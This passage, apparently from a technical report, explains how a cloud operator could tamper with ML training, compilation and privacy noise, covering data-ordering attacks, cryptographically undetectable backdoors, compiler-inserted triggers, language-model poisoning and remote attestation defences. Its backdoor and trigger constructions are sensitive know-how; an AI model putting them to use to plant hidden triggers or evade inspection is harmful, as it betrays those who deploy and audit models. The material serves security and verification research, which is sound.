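The operator could also cheat with numbers that pass every test. A generator computes its sequence from a starting number called a seed, so an operator who controls the seed can run the certification many times and keep the largest radius. Each run has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of overstating pA. Over 1,000 runs, the chance that at least one overstates it can reach 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The gain in radius would usually be tiny, because all the runs use genuine Gaussian noise. A known seed is much more serious for privacy, because anyone who can recompute the noise that hides a person's data can subtract it.

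### RNGGuard and the defaults in common libraries

Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, examined how 13 machine-learning frameworks and libraries choose their seeds, and found several seeds that an attacker could guess. Keras used the fixed text "global_seed" by default. JAX left the choice entirely to the user. TensorFlow Federated, which trains a model across many separate devices, based the seed for some of its privacy noise on the server's clock. If the clock counts in microseconds, an attacker who knows the server's starting time to within 10 seconds has only ten million seeds (about 2²³) to try.

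Private training needs a cryptographically secure generator, whose output nobody can feasibly predict without the seed. Only two of the libraries, Opacus and Diffprivlib, offered one. Opacus did not use its secure generator by default, and that generator depended on a package that had not been updated since 2021 and needed extra effort to work with current versions. Few projects tested whether their noise had the right distribution. JAX Privacy did so for Gaussian noise, TensorFlow did for two distributions when used through Keras, and PyTorch did only in a part that no machine-learning function uses. The others mostly ran simpler tests, such as whether the same seed gives the same numbers twice.

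Prabhu and colleagues then built RNGGuard, a tool that replaces unsafe random-number functions without changing a library's source code. It first searches the source for the few basic functions that produce random numbers and for everything that calls them. Python keeps a library in memory after a program first imports it, and lets other code replace the library's functions there. If the engineer imports RNGGuard before PyTorch, her training script will call the safe versions without further changes.

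In its static mode, RNGGuard gives PyTorch's functions a properly seeded generator, and uses a cryptographically secure one for private training. In its dynamic mode it also tests the numbers during training and issues a warning if the p-value is below 0.01. The added time can be considerable. Prabhu and colleagues measured one epoch, a single pass through the training data, on a CIFAR-10 classifier:

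| Mode | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|
| Without RNGGuard | 15 s | 55 s |
| Static | 22 s | about 64 s |
| Dynamic, training waits for each test | 132 s | 571 s |
| Dynamic, tests run alongside training | not given | 374 s |
| Dynamic, alongside, every tenth sequence tested | not given | 108 s |

The dynamic figures for private training come from a separate comparison of possible speed-ups. Elsewhere the paper gives the overhead of dynamic mode as 650%, which would be about 410 seconds rather than 571. With either overhead, few people would leave full testing on for a long training run.

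RNGGuard's runtime tests also use only 100 numbers at a time. Prabhu and colleagues showed that the tests could detect a blatant change, in which a function that should have produced Gaussian starting weights produced uniformly distributed ones, but they may miss subtler changes. For continuous distributions, RNGGuard uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which Dahiya and colleagues had also tried. Five of their twelve altered generators passed it at 100 numbers per test, even over 1,000 repetitions, and were detected only at 1,000 or 10,000 numbers. RNGGuard's static mode may protect better here because it replaces the suspect generator instead of trying to recognise it.

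RNGGuard is meant for weak defaults and malicious libraries, and Prabhu and colleagues do not consider a hostile operator. Judging by how it works, it would not stop one. RNGGuard relies on Python's ability to replace a function in memory, and whoever controls the Python interpreter can use the same ability to put the bad function back. Its safe generator also takes its seed from the operating system, whose memory the operator can change. On the hospital's own computers, where there is no hostile operator, RNGGuard would still protect the engineer from a library that takes its seed from the clock.

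### A generator inside a trusted execution environment

The generator might be better placed in the protected memory of a trusted execution environment. If it ran there, took its seed from the processor and signed its output, a tampered copy of NumPy could no longer distort the numbers without being detected.

The code that shapes random bits into Gaussian noise would have to move with it, because otherwise the operator could distort the noise even if the bits were perfectly random. Dahiya and colleagues write that designers of critical systems may need to include this code in the trusted computing base.

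With both parts inside the protected memory, the noise would be sound when it left, but the operator would control what happened to it afterwards. The operator could use different noise, request several batches and keep the one that gave the largest radius, or write 0.77 in the report without computing it. The hospital would have a signed list of good random numbers but no evidence that they had been added to its X-ray.

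Generating the noise at the hospital has the same weakness. Voráček and Hein point out that one set of noise can serve for every image, so the engineer could generate it once and upload it, but she could not tell whether the operator used it. She could instead add the noise herself and send only the noisy images. Dahiya and colleagues suggest that an operator could then remove her noise with a denoising model and add its own, though they did not test this.

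Suppose the protected program also adds the noise and counts the labels, and only the classifier runs outside, on the GPU. An operator who answers "no pneumonia" to all 10,000 noisy copies would get the highest possible radius, 0.80. The certificate would not apply to the classifier the hospital chose, although it would be correct for whatever gave those answers, since Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers any classifier, including one that always gives the same label.

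To rule this out, the classifier must also run in protected memory, which is harder because it does most of the computing. Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022), in *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, list efficient ways of dividing a machine-learning program between protected and ordinary memory as a topic for future work. The certified classifier must also be the one that processes the real scans. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and the other label from then on. It would pass certification with the largest radius that the number of samples allows. An operator can produce the same effect by swapping classifiers after certification.

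## What can be replaced in training, compilation and privacy protection

A training program also uses random numbers to choose the order of its data and the starting values of its weights. An operator who controls those choices can change the hospital's model without altering the data or the script the engineer uploaded. The operator can also tamper with the compiler's work when it turns the trained model into GPU instructions, and with the random noise a server is supposed to add to protect patients' data.

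### The right data in the wrong order

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For each small batch of examples, the program calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error on that batch, then adjusts the weights slightly. The hospital's script specifies a new random order of examples for every epoch.

Order matters because each batch acts on weights that earlier batches have already moved. Imagine a model with a single weight that starts at 0, and two examples that pull it halfway towards 0 and halfway towards 1. If the example that prefers 0 comes first, the weight ends at 0.5, and if it comes second, the weight ends at 0.25. For N batches, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, write the weights θ after one epoch as

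θ_(N+1) = θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σ_(k<j) ∇∇Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇L_k(θ₁) + terms of order N³η³

Here Lⱼ is the error on batch j, ∇ denotes the rate of change with respect to the weights, and η is the size of each adjustment. The first sum is the same whatever order the batches come in, but the second depends on the order because it pairs each batch with those before it. The order is random in an honest run, but an attacker can choose it to change the second sum.

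Shumailov and colleagues assumed an attacker who cannot see the hospital's model but controls the path between storage and the training program, for example through the operating system. During the first epoch the attacker only watches, and trains a small model of its own on the passing data. From then on, it uses that model's errors to put the data in a harmful order. They tried four such orders on two image collections and a set of news articles, and measured accuracy on new examples:

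| Data | Random order | Whole batches reordered | Examples moved between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of image) | 91% | 78–80% | 26–31% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of image) | 76% | 51–54% | 18–31% |
| AG News (news topics) | 91% | 90–92% | 57–89% |

The lowest image scores understate the damage because they come from the first epoch, when the attacker was still watching. In nearly all later epochs, the models did little better than guessing. Reordering whole batches does much less damage. It hardly affected the news classifier, and in runs that resampled the data every epoch, it never lowered scores by more than about 3 percentage points on any of the three datasets.

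If a classifier only guessed, the hospital would notice as soon as it tested the classifier on its own labelled scans. It would probably miss a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen output when an input contains a particular trigger. Shumailov and colleagues planted backdoors by training models on ordinary, correctly labelled images, chosen so that their combined effect on the weights resembled that of images with the trigger. Their most successful attack made the model give the attacker's label to 91% of images with the trigger, compared with nearly 100% when they trained on images that contained it. An attacker who could not see the model reached 68% at best. The average over all twelve combinations of trigger, batch size and access was 45%, compared with 10% by chance. Accuracy on clean images stayed within about two percentage points of normal.

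To create these backdoors, the attacker changed the order of the data and also chose which images to use, repeating some and leaving out others. The paper presents the backdoors as the result of reordering alone. A record of how often the program used each image would expose the repetitions and omissions, provided the operator could not falsify it.

The finished weights are a poor substitute for such a record, because a model cannot always be traced to one set of training examples. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) introduces "forging", which means finding different examples that produce almost the same change in the weights. If the hospital had promised to leave out the scans of patients who refused consent, an operator who used them anyway might be able to produce a training log that omits them but leads to much the same weights.

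A later defence takes the choice of order away from the operator. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) computes the seed for the starting weights and the data order from the dataset, so changing one bit of one example gives a completely different order. The hospital can compute the same seed and knows which order an honest run must follow, but it still needs evidence that the run followed it. More recent attacks that change only the order look milder. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports only a modest loss of accuracy over five epochs from placing a short, hostile selection of unchanged examples first. The same paper found that adding 200 malicious samples could leave accuracy 10% below normal after five epochs even though the learner shuffled everything, so a random order does not protect against bad data.

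### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some cases the engineer cannot detect a backdoor by inspecting the returned model. Their backdoors let anyone who holds a secret key flip the label of any input by changing it slightly. They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one.

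#### When the inspector can only ask questions

With black-box access, the engineer can send the model scans and read its labels but cannot look inside. A dishonest trainer can then plant a backdoor in any classifier. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and checks whether another part is a valid digital signature on it. If it is, the backdoor determines the output, and otherwise the original classifier does. Nobody without the private key can therefore find even one input on which the two models differ, even by testing a million scans.

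The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which digital signatures also require. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. However, the construction doesn't hide the signature check from someone who can read the model, and that person might well find it suspicious in an X-ray classifier.

#### When the inspector sees every weight

With white-box access, the engineer also has the architecture, all the weights and the training data. Here Goldwasser and colleagues have results only for particular kinds of network. The main one concerns random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer of the network is random and training never changes it:

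h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

The expression ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the pixels of the image x, each multiplied by a random Gaussian number, and bᵢ is a random shift. Each cosine is one feature. The program learns only the weights wᵢ, and the sign of the total gives the label.

A dishonest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ from a slightly different distribution. They still look Gaussian, but for one secret pattern s, ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is nearly always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an X-ray therefore shifts the angle in each cosine by about half a turn, so a feature of 0.81 becomes about −0.81. The total of the features also changes sign, which flips the label. The trainer otherwise runs the standard algorithm on the agreed data.

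To detect this, the engineer would have to tell the altered numbers from true Gaussian ones. This is a version of continuous learning with errors, a problem at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids called lattices. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same lattice problems. Seeing the random numbers would not help her. The distorted generators in the robustness experiments failed simple tests once the samples were large enough, but no efficient test can find this distortion unless the lattice problems are easier than cryptographers assume. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint, sparse pattern in random data.

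A proof that the cloud company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data could therefore rule out a backdoor only if it also covered the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, the company could prove it drew them correctly, or several servers could generate them jointly, provided at least one server is honest.

#### How far the result reaches

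The white-box theorem covers networks with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed, but most networks in use train every layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that in this setting the inspector knows which distribution clean weights should follow, so whether a backdoor is detectable is a clearer question than it is for an ordinary trained network. The key also leaks on first use, because anyone who has both the original and the altered X-ray can subtract one from the other and apply the difference to any other scan.

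The backdoor may also give its owner less power than it seems. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. Undetectability then helps the attacker less, because the model was vulnerable to everyone.

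Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor without that weakness. Their networks also start with a fixed random layer, which compresses the input, but many trained layers can follow if they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Again the trainer alters only how the first layer's random numbers are generated. Here, though, the key gives, for any input, a distant input that the network maps to almost the same output. Without the key, finding any two distant inputs with outputs nearly as close would require breaking standard cryptographic assumptions. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing whether the backdoor is there. If the first layer reduces n numbers to m, her advantage is on the order of √(m/n), or about 1% for a million pixels reduced to 100 features.

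Some evidence suggests that these constructions are practical. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the lattice-based version with two ordinary Python libraries for numerical work, and their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models. A handful of tests is much weaker evidence than a proof, and most of their results use an approximation of the secret distribution, but they do show that an attacker doesn't need special cryptographic software. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* both target the pre-trained image classifiers that people download, though Bogdanov and colleagues note that such work relies on weaker notions of undetectability than their own.

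A supplier of bad data has less power than the operator of the machine. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the training program can learn the secret rule from those examples, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's recovery of the rule succeeded or failed together. The defender has to obtain labelled examples of the trigger, which may be difficult before an attack. Kaneko's argument doesn't cover the cryptographic backdoors, because they enter through the training program's random numbers or directly through the weights, and the operator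 of a rented machine controls both.

#### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The engineer cannot rely on further training to destroy a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that gradient descent leaves unchanged. They also analysed a form of randomised smoothing, which removes a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change the key makes. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can therefore plan a larger change.

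*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a stronger remedy for a narrower class of problems. Its example is a program that adds two numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number such as 7, asks for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then asks for the sum of the two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many random choices is almost certainly correct, and the user doesn't need to find out which inputs give wrong answers.

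A similar procedure can remove backdoors from a model if the true labels nearly follow a linear or polynomial function, or one dominated by a few simple patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. This assumption is about the true labels, not the model, so a dishonest trainer can't violate it. It probably doesn't hold for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays.

### A backdoor that the compiler adds

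The hospital could train the classifier on its own computers, check everything, and then ask the cloud company to compile it for the rented GPUs. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *ImpNet* that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor at this point, much as Thompson's compiler did to the login program. They modified TVM, a widely used machine-learning compiler, so that the compiled program also checked each input for a trigger. If it found one, the program returned the attacker's answer instead of the model's.

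The image trigger is a pattern of tiny colour changes in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, so the right one would almost certainly not appear by chance in test data. The text trigger depends on the spacing between repetitions of a common word and has only about 4.8 million possible patterns under the paper's assumptions. Clifford and colleagues found no match in all of Wikipedia, but someone who knew the type of trigger and could test 1,000 texts a second would try every pattern in about 80 minutes.

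The backdoor worked on 100% of inputs with the trigger and had no effect on inputs without it. This is unsurprising, because the attacker adds an explicit rule to the program and doesn't have to train the model to follow it.

The engineer's earlier checks could not have found the backdoor, since it did not exist until compilation. The backdoor does not change the weights, so methods that search them for anomalies find nothing. It does add code to the compiled program. Clifford and colleagues examined one such program with Ghidra, a tool for analysing programs without their source code, and found about 600 additional lines in a function of 12,000. They thought an expert who knew exactly what to look for might recognise these lines, but considered detection impractical in general.

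Adding noise to each image, or compressing it, could disable this trigger. The hospital could also run the model on each scan with and without noise and investigate if the answers were completely different, which would double the computation. Clifford and colleagues expected a better trigger to work despite both measures. A signature on the compiled file would not reveal a bad compiler, just as it does not reveal a compromised build system. Clifford and colleagues concluded that the remedy is provenance, a verifiable record of how the compiler produced this file from that model.

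An honest compiler can also activate a backdoor. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes an attack that exploits small differences between a model's behaviour before and after compilation. The attacker prepares a model that labels images correctly before compilation, with or without the trigger, but is meant to respond to the trigger after compilation. Quantisation can activate a backdoor too. Clifford and colleagues cite earlier attacks in which the backdoor stayed dormant at full precision but succeeded more than 99% of the time in the quantised model. In these cases the model was malicious from the start, so evidence that the agreed compiler ran would not help. The hospital would have to examine the compiled or quantised version it intends to use.

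Defences have made more progress for conventional software. Clifford and colleagues describe tools that check whether a compiler's optimisations preserved a program's meaning, and a formally verified compiler for the C language, but they also cite work showing that a correct optimisation can still break a security guarantee. The engineer could avoid the cloud company's compiler by compiling the model at the hospital with one she trusts. This would give her a reference copy of the right file, but the operator could still run a different file or change the model in memory. Clifford and colleagues cite another attack, in which someone with partial control over the operating system altered a model's weights while it was running. The backdoor worked about 96% of the time and reduced ordinary accuracy by only 0.3%.

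### Privacy noise that the server never adds

Suppose ten hospitals want to train a classifier together without pooling their X-rays. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own X-rays and sends the resulting changes in the weights to a server. The server combines the changes and sends back an improved model. Because the changes can reveal the X-rays used in training, the server is supposed to combine them in a way that shows it only the total, and to add random noise to that total.

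The noise is supposed to provide differential privacy, which means that adding or removing any one patient's record multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Many versions also allow a small probability, δ, of exceeding that limit.

A single result can't show that the server added noise, because differential privacy is a property of all the results the procedure could have produced. If the server reports 417 cases of pneumonia, the true number may be 412 with noise of 5, or 417 with no noise. The server could even add 5 to every count, which would look plausible but protect nobody. Its operator also has a motive to cheat, because a model trained with less noise is usually more accurate, which would please the hospitals.

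An auditor can plant a record and measure how reliably its presence can be detected from the results. If it is detected too often, the promised protection is missing. But a failure to detect the record doesn't prove that the protection is there, because a better test might have succeeded. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) describes such a case involving DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, which limits each example's influence on the weights and adds noise. Some programs group the data into batches and then shuffle only the batches, so the same examples always stay together. A search of public code, mostly for training without privacy, found this mistake in 290 files and the usual order in about 10,800. An audit could detect the mistake only if the auditor had the strongest powers that the paper considers. A dishonest server can also add the proper noise only when it suspects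 an audit.

#### A secure total that contains one hospital's data

Secure aggregation hides individual contributions with random masks that cancel out. If one hospital's change is 5 and another's is 3, they can agree on a secret number such as 17. The first adds it and sends 22, and the second subtracts it and sends −14. The server learns only that the total is 8. This protection assumes that the total really combines several hospitals' data.

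*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2022) shows how a server can violate that assumption without breaking the masks. The server sends one hospital the normal model and sends the others a version altered so that their training produces no changes. The others then contribute only zeros, so the total equals the first hospital's contribution. Everyone follows the masking protocol correctly, and no hospital can detect the attack from its own messages.

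Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation*, studied a server that surrounds its target with fake participants. In their setting, each participant is supposed to add a small share of the noise. The fake ones add none, and the server can subtract whatever they sent. In a group of ten, the real hospital's share would have only about 32% (1/√10) of the intended standard deviation. Both papers describe researchers' experiments, not the behavior of any company's server.

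The hospitals can defeat the first attack by comparing hashes of the models they received, as long as they can communicate over a channel the server can't alter. To defeat the second, they need to know that the other participants are real. *Separation of Powers in Federated Learning* (2021) proposes dividing each hospital's changes among several servers that run inside trusted execution environments. The hospitals also use a shared secret key to rearrange the numbers in the same way, so the averaging still works. Someone who broke into every server would see only scrambled changes. But a fake participant would presumably have the key too, and the scrambling gives no evidence that anybody added noise.

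### The evidence that each stage would need

The hospital could ask for the following evidence, but a statement from the operator's own machine would not supply any of it.

| Stage | What the operator replaces | Check that fails | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The random order or selection of the data | Hashes of the data and the script | The run used each example as agreed, in an order the operator did not choose |
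| Training | The random numbers in the first layer | Inspection of all the weights and training data | The numbers came from a source the operator could not control, and the run used them |
| Compilation | The compiler, or the file it produces | Audit of the model before compilation, or a signature on the compiled file | The agreed compiler made this exact file from the agreed model, and the machine ran it |
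| Privacy protection | The noise | Examination of the published result | The agreed code added unpredictable noise before anyone saw the result |
| Privacy protection | The model or the participants in secure aggregation | Each hospital's own record of the protocol | All participants were real and received the same model |

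## How remote attestation identifies the code that is running

Signatures can supply part of this evidence. Whoever ran the compiler can sign a record of the build to show the hospital that the agreed compiler made a file. But a signature on a file cannot show that the rented machine later loaded it. For that, the hospital needs a statement from the machine's hardware about the loaded code, signed with a key that the operator cannot use. Remote attestation is the procedure for obtaining and checking such a statement.

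### What signatures and provenance records establish

The developer of the hospital's safety filter may want customers to be able to recognise the genuine weights. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for this. A model often consists of many files, so the signing program hashes each one and writes a manifest. The manifest lists every file's path with its hash, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. A single signature on the manifest covers the whole model. The software from OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the format, can sign with an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore.

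Sigstore is a signing service that lets developers sign models without having to protect a private key for years. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the service issues a certificate tied to the identity of the developer or the training program, valid just long enough to sign one model. It also records each signature in a log, which a company can check for models that an insider has signed in its name. Some large publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The tools are still new, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) is labelled "alpha".

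A provenance record adds information about how the file was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification now at version 1.2, defines three levels of assurance for builds. For the hospital's compiled classifier, the record would name the build platform and the sources it used. At the higher levels, the record is harder for an intruder in the build platform to forge. The levels do not protect against a producer who deliberately writes malicious software. A package's level is also independent of its dependencies' levels, so a library with a high level can depend on packages with low ones.

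One of SLSA's guiding principles is "Trust platforms, verify artifacts". A security engineer examines a few build platforms by hand, and software then checks that each file came from one of them. The hospital can follow this principle for the machines that build its files, but it has no trusted platform to run those files on.

The word "attestation" has a different meaning in SLSA and in in-toto, the specification SLSA partly relies on for the format of its signed records. There, an attestation is a signed statement about a file by whoever built or reviewed it. It does not provide what Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call "computational integrity", the assurance that a computer ran the program it claims to have run.

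### Isolation and memory encryption

A trusted execution environment (TEE) builds something like Wilhelm and colleagues' sealed computer into an ordinary processor. It first has to keep the operator out of the program's memory, because otherwise the operator could let the original program pass the check and then change it.

Intel SGX, an early version of this technology, protects one program at a time in a region of memory called an enclave. *SECURETF* (Quoc, Gregor and colleagues, 2021) used SGX to run the machine-learning framework TensorFlow on untrusted machines. The enclave had only about 94 megabytes of usable memory, but a language model with 7 billion weights needs 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The newer Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine or confidential VM. It has its own operating system, so existing software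 can run in it unchanged.

The processor encrypts a confidential VM's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, and detects attempts to corrupt that memory or restore its old contents. The operator therefore cannot read the filter's drafts or alter its code, but can still stop the filter because the hypervisor decides when the VM runs. The trusted computing base no longer includes the hypervisor or the cloud company's staff, but it still includes the processor and the operating system inside the VM.

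### Measuring the code at launch

Isolation alone would not help the hospital, because the operator could start a confidential VM with its own program inside. The hardware therefore hashes what it loads. It starts with a fixed value M, and for each component it computes

M′ = H(M ‖ H(component))

where H is a cryptographic hash function and ‖ means that one string follows the other. The result M′ takes the place of M before the next component loads. If the VM loads firmware, then an operating system, then the filter, the final value depends on all three and on their order. Anyone who has the same three files can calculate it, and nobody can feasibly find a different set that gives the same value.

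This chain also stops a malicious component from hiding. Whatever loads a component hashes it before starting it, and software can only add to the chain, so a tampered operating system cannot remove its own recorded hash. To get back to the expected value, it would have to find an input that hashes to a chosen result. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe this process for a device that starts from permanent memory. The permanent code measures the bootloader, which measures the operating system, which can then measure an application. Nothing measures the permanent code, so someone, typically the manufacturer, has to vouch for it.

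### The signed report and how to check it

The hardware must sign the measurement, because an operator could otherwise copy the right value from a website. In a typical design, each chip derives an identity key from a secret set at manufacture. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the public half of that key, and the identity key certifies the key that signs attestation reports. Anyone who knows the manufacturer's public key can follow this chain of certificates from the report to the manufacturer.

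With Intel TDX, the VM first gets a report of its measurements from a protected Intel module on the same machine (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026, *ENCLAVEX*). It passes this report to a second protected program, the Quoting Enclave, which signs it with an attestation key. The attestation key is signed with another key, which Intel has certified. The VM sends the signed report, called a quote, to the hospital, which checks the certificates with Intel's certification service.

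The operator could run the filter once, save the genuine report, and resend it every week while running something else. The hospital prevents this by choosing a fresh random number, called a nonce, and accepting only a report that contains it. The program inside the VM also generates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in the report. Otherwise, the operator could show the hospital a genuine report from one VM and receive the hospital's letters on another machine.

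The engineer's software would then make these checks:

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The signature is valid and the certificates lead to the manufacturer | A report written by ordinary software |
| The manufacturer has not revoked the certificates, and the firmware is recent | A chip with a compromised key or a known flaw |
| The nonce is the one the hospital just sent | A saved report |
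| Debugging is off | A protected program whose memory the operator can inspect |
| The measurement equals the reference value | Different code or settings |
| The public key in the report is the one securing the connection | A different machine at the other end |

The reference value needs a trustworthy origin, because otherwise the operator could publish the measurement of its own program. The best option is for the hospital to assemble the VM's contents and calculate the value itself. For software that others supply, it has to either rely on the supplier's value or rebuild the software and compare the result. Manufacturers and software suppliers have not yet settled on a common format for these values. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* include a proposed format, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, which was still a draft in 2026.

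A fake run normally cannot produce a report that passes these checks. Suppose the engineer again starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the filter ran, and thinks a cheating operator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a valid report by attacking the chip or relaying a report from elsewhere. If an honest machine always produces a valid report, receiving one raises the odds to 19,000 to 1. The cryptography alone would justify far higher odds, so this figure depends almost entirely on how well the hardware resists attack.

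### Who does the checking

RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, is an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. It is not itself a standard, but other work on attestation uses its names for the parties. The *attester*, here the measured VM, produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* compares the evidence with reference values and with endorsements, the manufacturer's signed statements about the hardware. The *relying party* acts on the verifier's result.

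The hospital can be both verifier and relying party. If it uses a separate verifier, the evidence can reach it by two routes. In the "passport" model, the VM sends its evidence to the verifier and then passes the verifier's result to the hospital. In the "background check" model, the VM sends its evidence to the hospital, which forwards it to the verifier.

The verifier becomes part of the trusted computing base, so it matters who runs it. If the cloud company checks its own machines and tells the hospital that they passed, the hospital is again relying on the operator's statement. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party can first ask the verifier to attest itself. But the hospital must eventually trust some software without attestation, and the simplest choice is software on its own computers.

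### Releasing a key only after the check

It is safer for the hospital to encrypt its letters before uploading them and to send the decryption key only to a VM that has passed the checks. If the operator swaps the filter, the VM fails the checks and never receives the key, so the replacement cannot read the letters. If the hospital uploaded unencrypted letters and checked the measurement afterwards, the operator would have read them before the hospital discovered the swap.

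A program called a key broker can check attestation evidence automatically. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which software inside the VM requests a secret from an external key broker, which releases it only if the evidence is acceptable. The secret may be the key that decrypts a model, so a developer can let a hospital or cloud company run a proprietary filter without letting either copy its weights.

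Key release can also tie an answer to the program that produced it. If a signing key exists only in protected memory and the attestation report identifies the matching public key, a valid signature on an answer shows that the measured software signed it.

Someone may still be able to get into a VM whose measurement is correct. Many companies manage their programs with Kubernetes, software that starts and stops programs across many machines. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a running confidential VM and work there with full privileges, which would not change the measurement taken at launch. Their system, EnclaveX, therefore measures the machine-learning application separately. A module in the VM's operating system hashes the running application and signs the result, and a key service then gives the decryption keys to that application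 only. EnclaveX also disables the functions that would let the administrator copy the application's memory.

### Extending the protection to GPUs

A CPU's TEE protects only the CPU's own memory, but most of a large model's computation runs on a GPU. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that blocks the host's access and produces a separate attestation report.

Schambach and colleagues describe how software in the confidential VM checks this report:

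1. It sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU returns its measurements and the nonce with a signature.
2. It follows the certificates from the signing key, which the GPU derives each time it starts, to an identity key embedded in the device and on to NVIDIA.
3. It asks NVIDIA's online service whether any of these certificates has been revoked.
4. It fetches NVIDIA's reference values for the driver and firmware versions in the report, and compares every measurement with them.

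The hospital does not need to see the GPU's report, because a program in the VM checks it and the VM's measurement shows that the agreed checking program was present. NVIDIA also offers a remote service that evaluates the processor's and GPU's reports together. Either way, the GPU's report covers only the chip, its mode and its supporting software. The filter's code and weights come from the VM, so evidence about them must also come from the VM.

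The VM and the GPU establish a shared secret key and use it to encrypt the data that passes between them, with a method that also detects changes to the data. When a model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs share the work and exchange intermediate results many times a second. B200 and B300 GPUs can encrypt these exchanges too.

#### Graphcore's alternative

*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental design by Microsoft and the chip company Graphcore. The design puts the root of trust on the board of Graphcore's accelerator, the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), and needs no TEE in the host's processor. With a GPU, software on the host directs the work step by step, so the user must trust it. Graphcore's compiler schedules all the work in advance, including every data transfer, so the host only has to deliver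 encrypted blocks.

When a small security chip on the board first starts, it generates a secret that even the manufacturer never learns. At each later start, the chip derives its keys from that secret and the hash of the firmware it is about to run. If the firmware changes, the chip derives a different attestation key, so the new firmware cannot sign as the old version.

To train a model, the developer compiles the training program on a trusted computer, which also produces a manifest describing the job. The developer and the data owners encrypt and upload their contributions. The security chip puts the accelerator into trusted mode, clears its memory, and signs a report that includes the manifest's measurement. Once the parties have checked the report and sent their keys, they can go offline. To get a reference value without having to trust each other, the parties can each compile the same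 script and confirm that they get the same manifest.

The design would also detect the attack in which a malicious platform reorders training data. Each encrypted block has a unique number based on its data stream and its position in that stream. The accelerator checks that number before accepting the block, so a host that delivered blocks in a different order would trigger an error. The host also could not substitute its own examples, because it lacks the encryption key.

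Vaswani and colleagues measured an overhead below 5% on standard training jobs. In their prototype hardware, the security chip was separate from the accelerator and the links between accelerators were not encrypted, which left both connections open to someone with physical access. They said a later generation could close these gaps, and that turning the work into a product would still take significant effort.

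### One request to a hosted model

Suppose the hospital now uses a language model that another company hosts. A request could go through the following steps, from preparation to answer:

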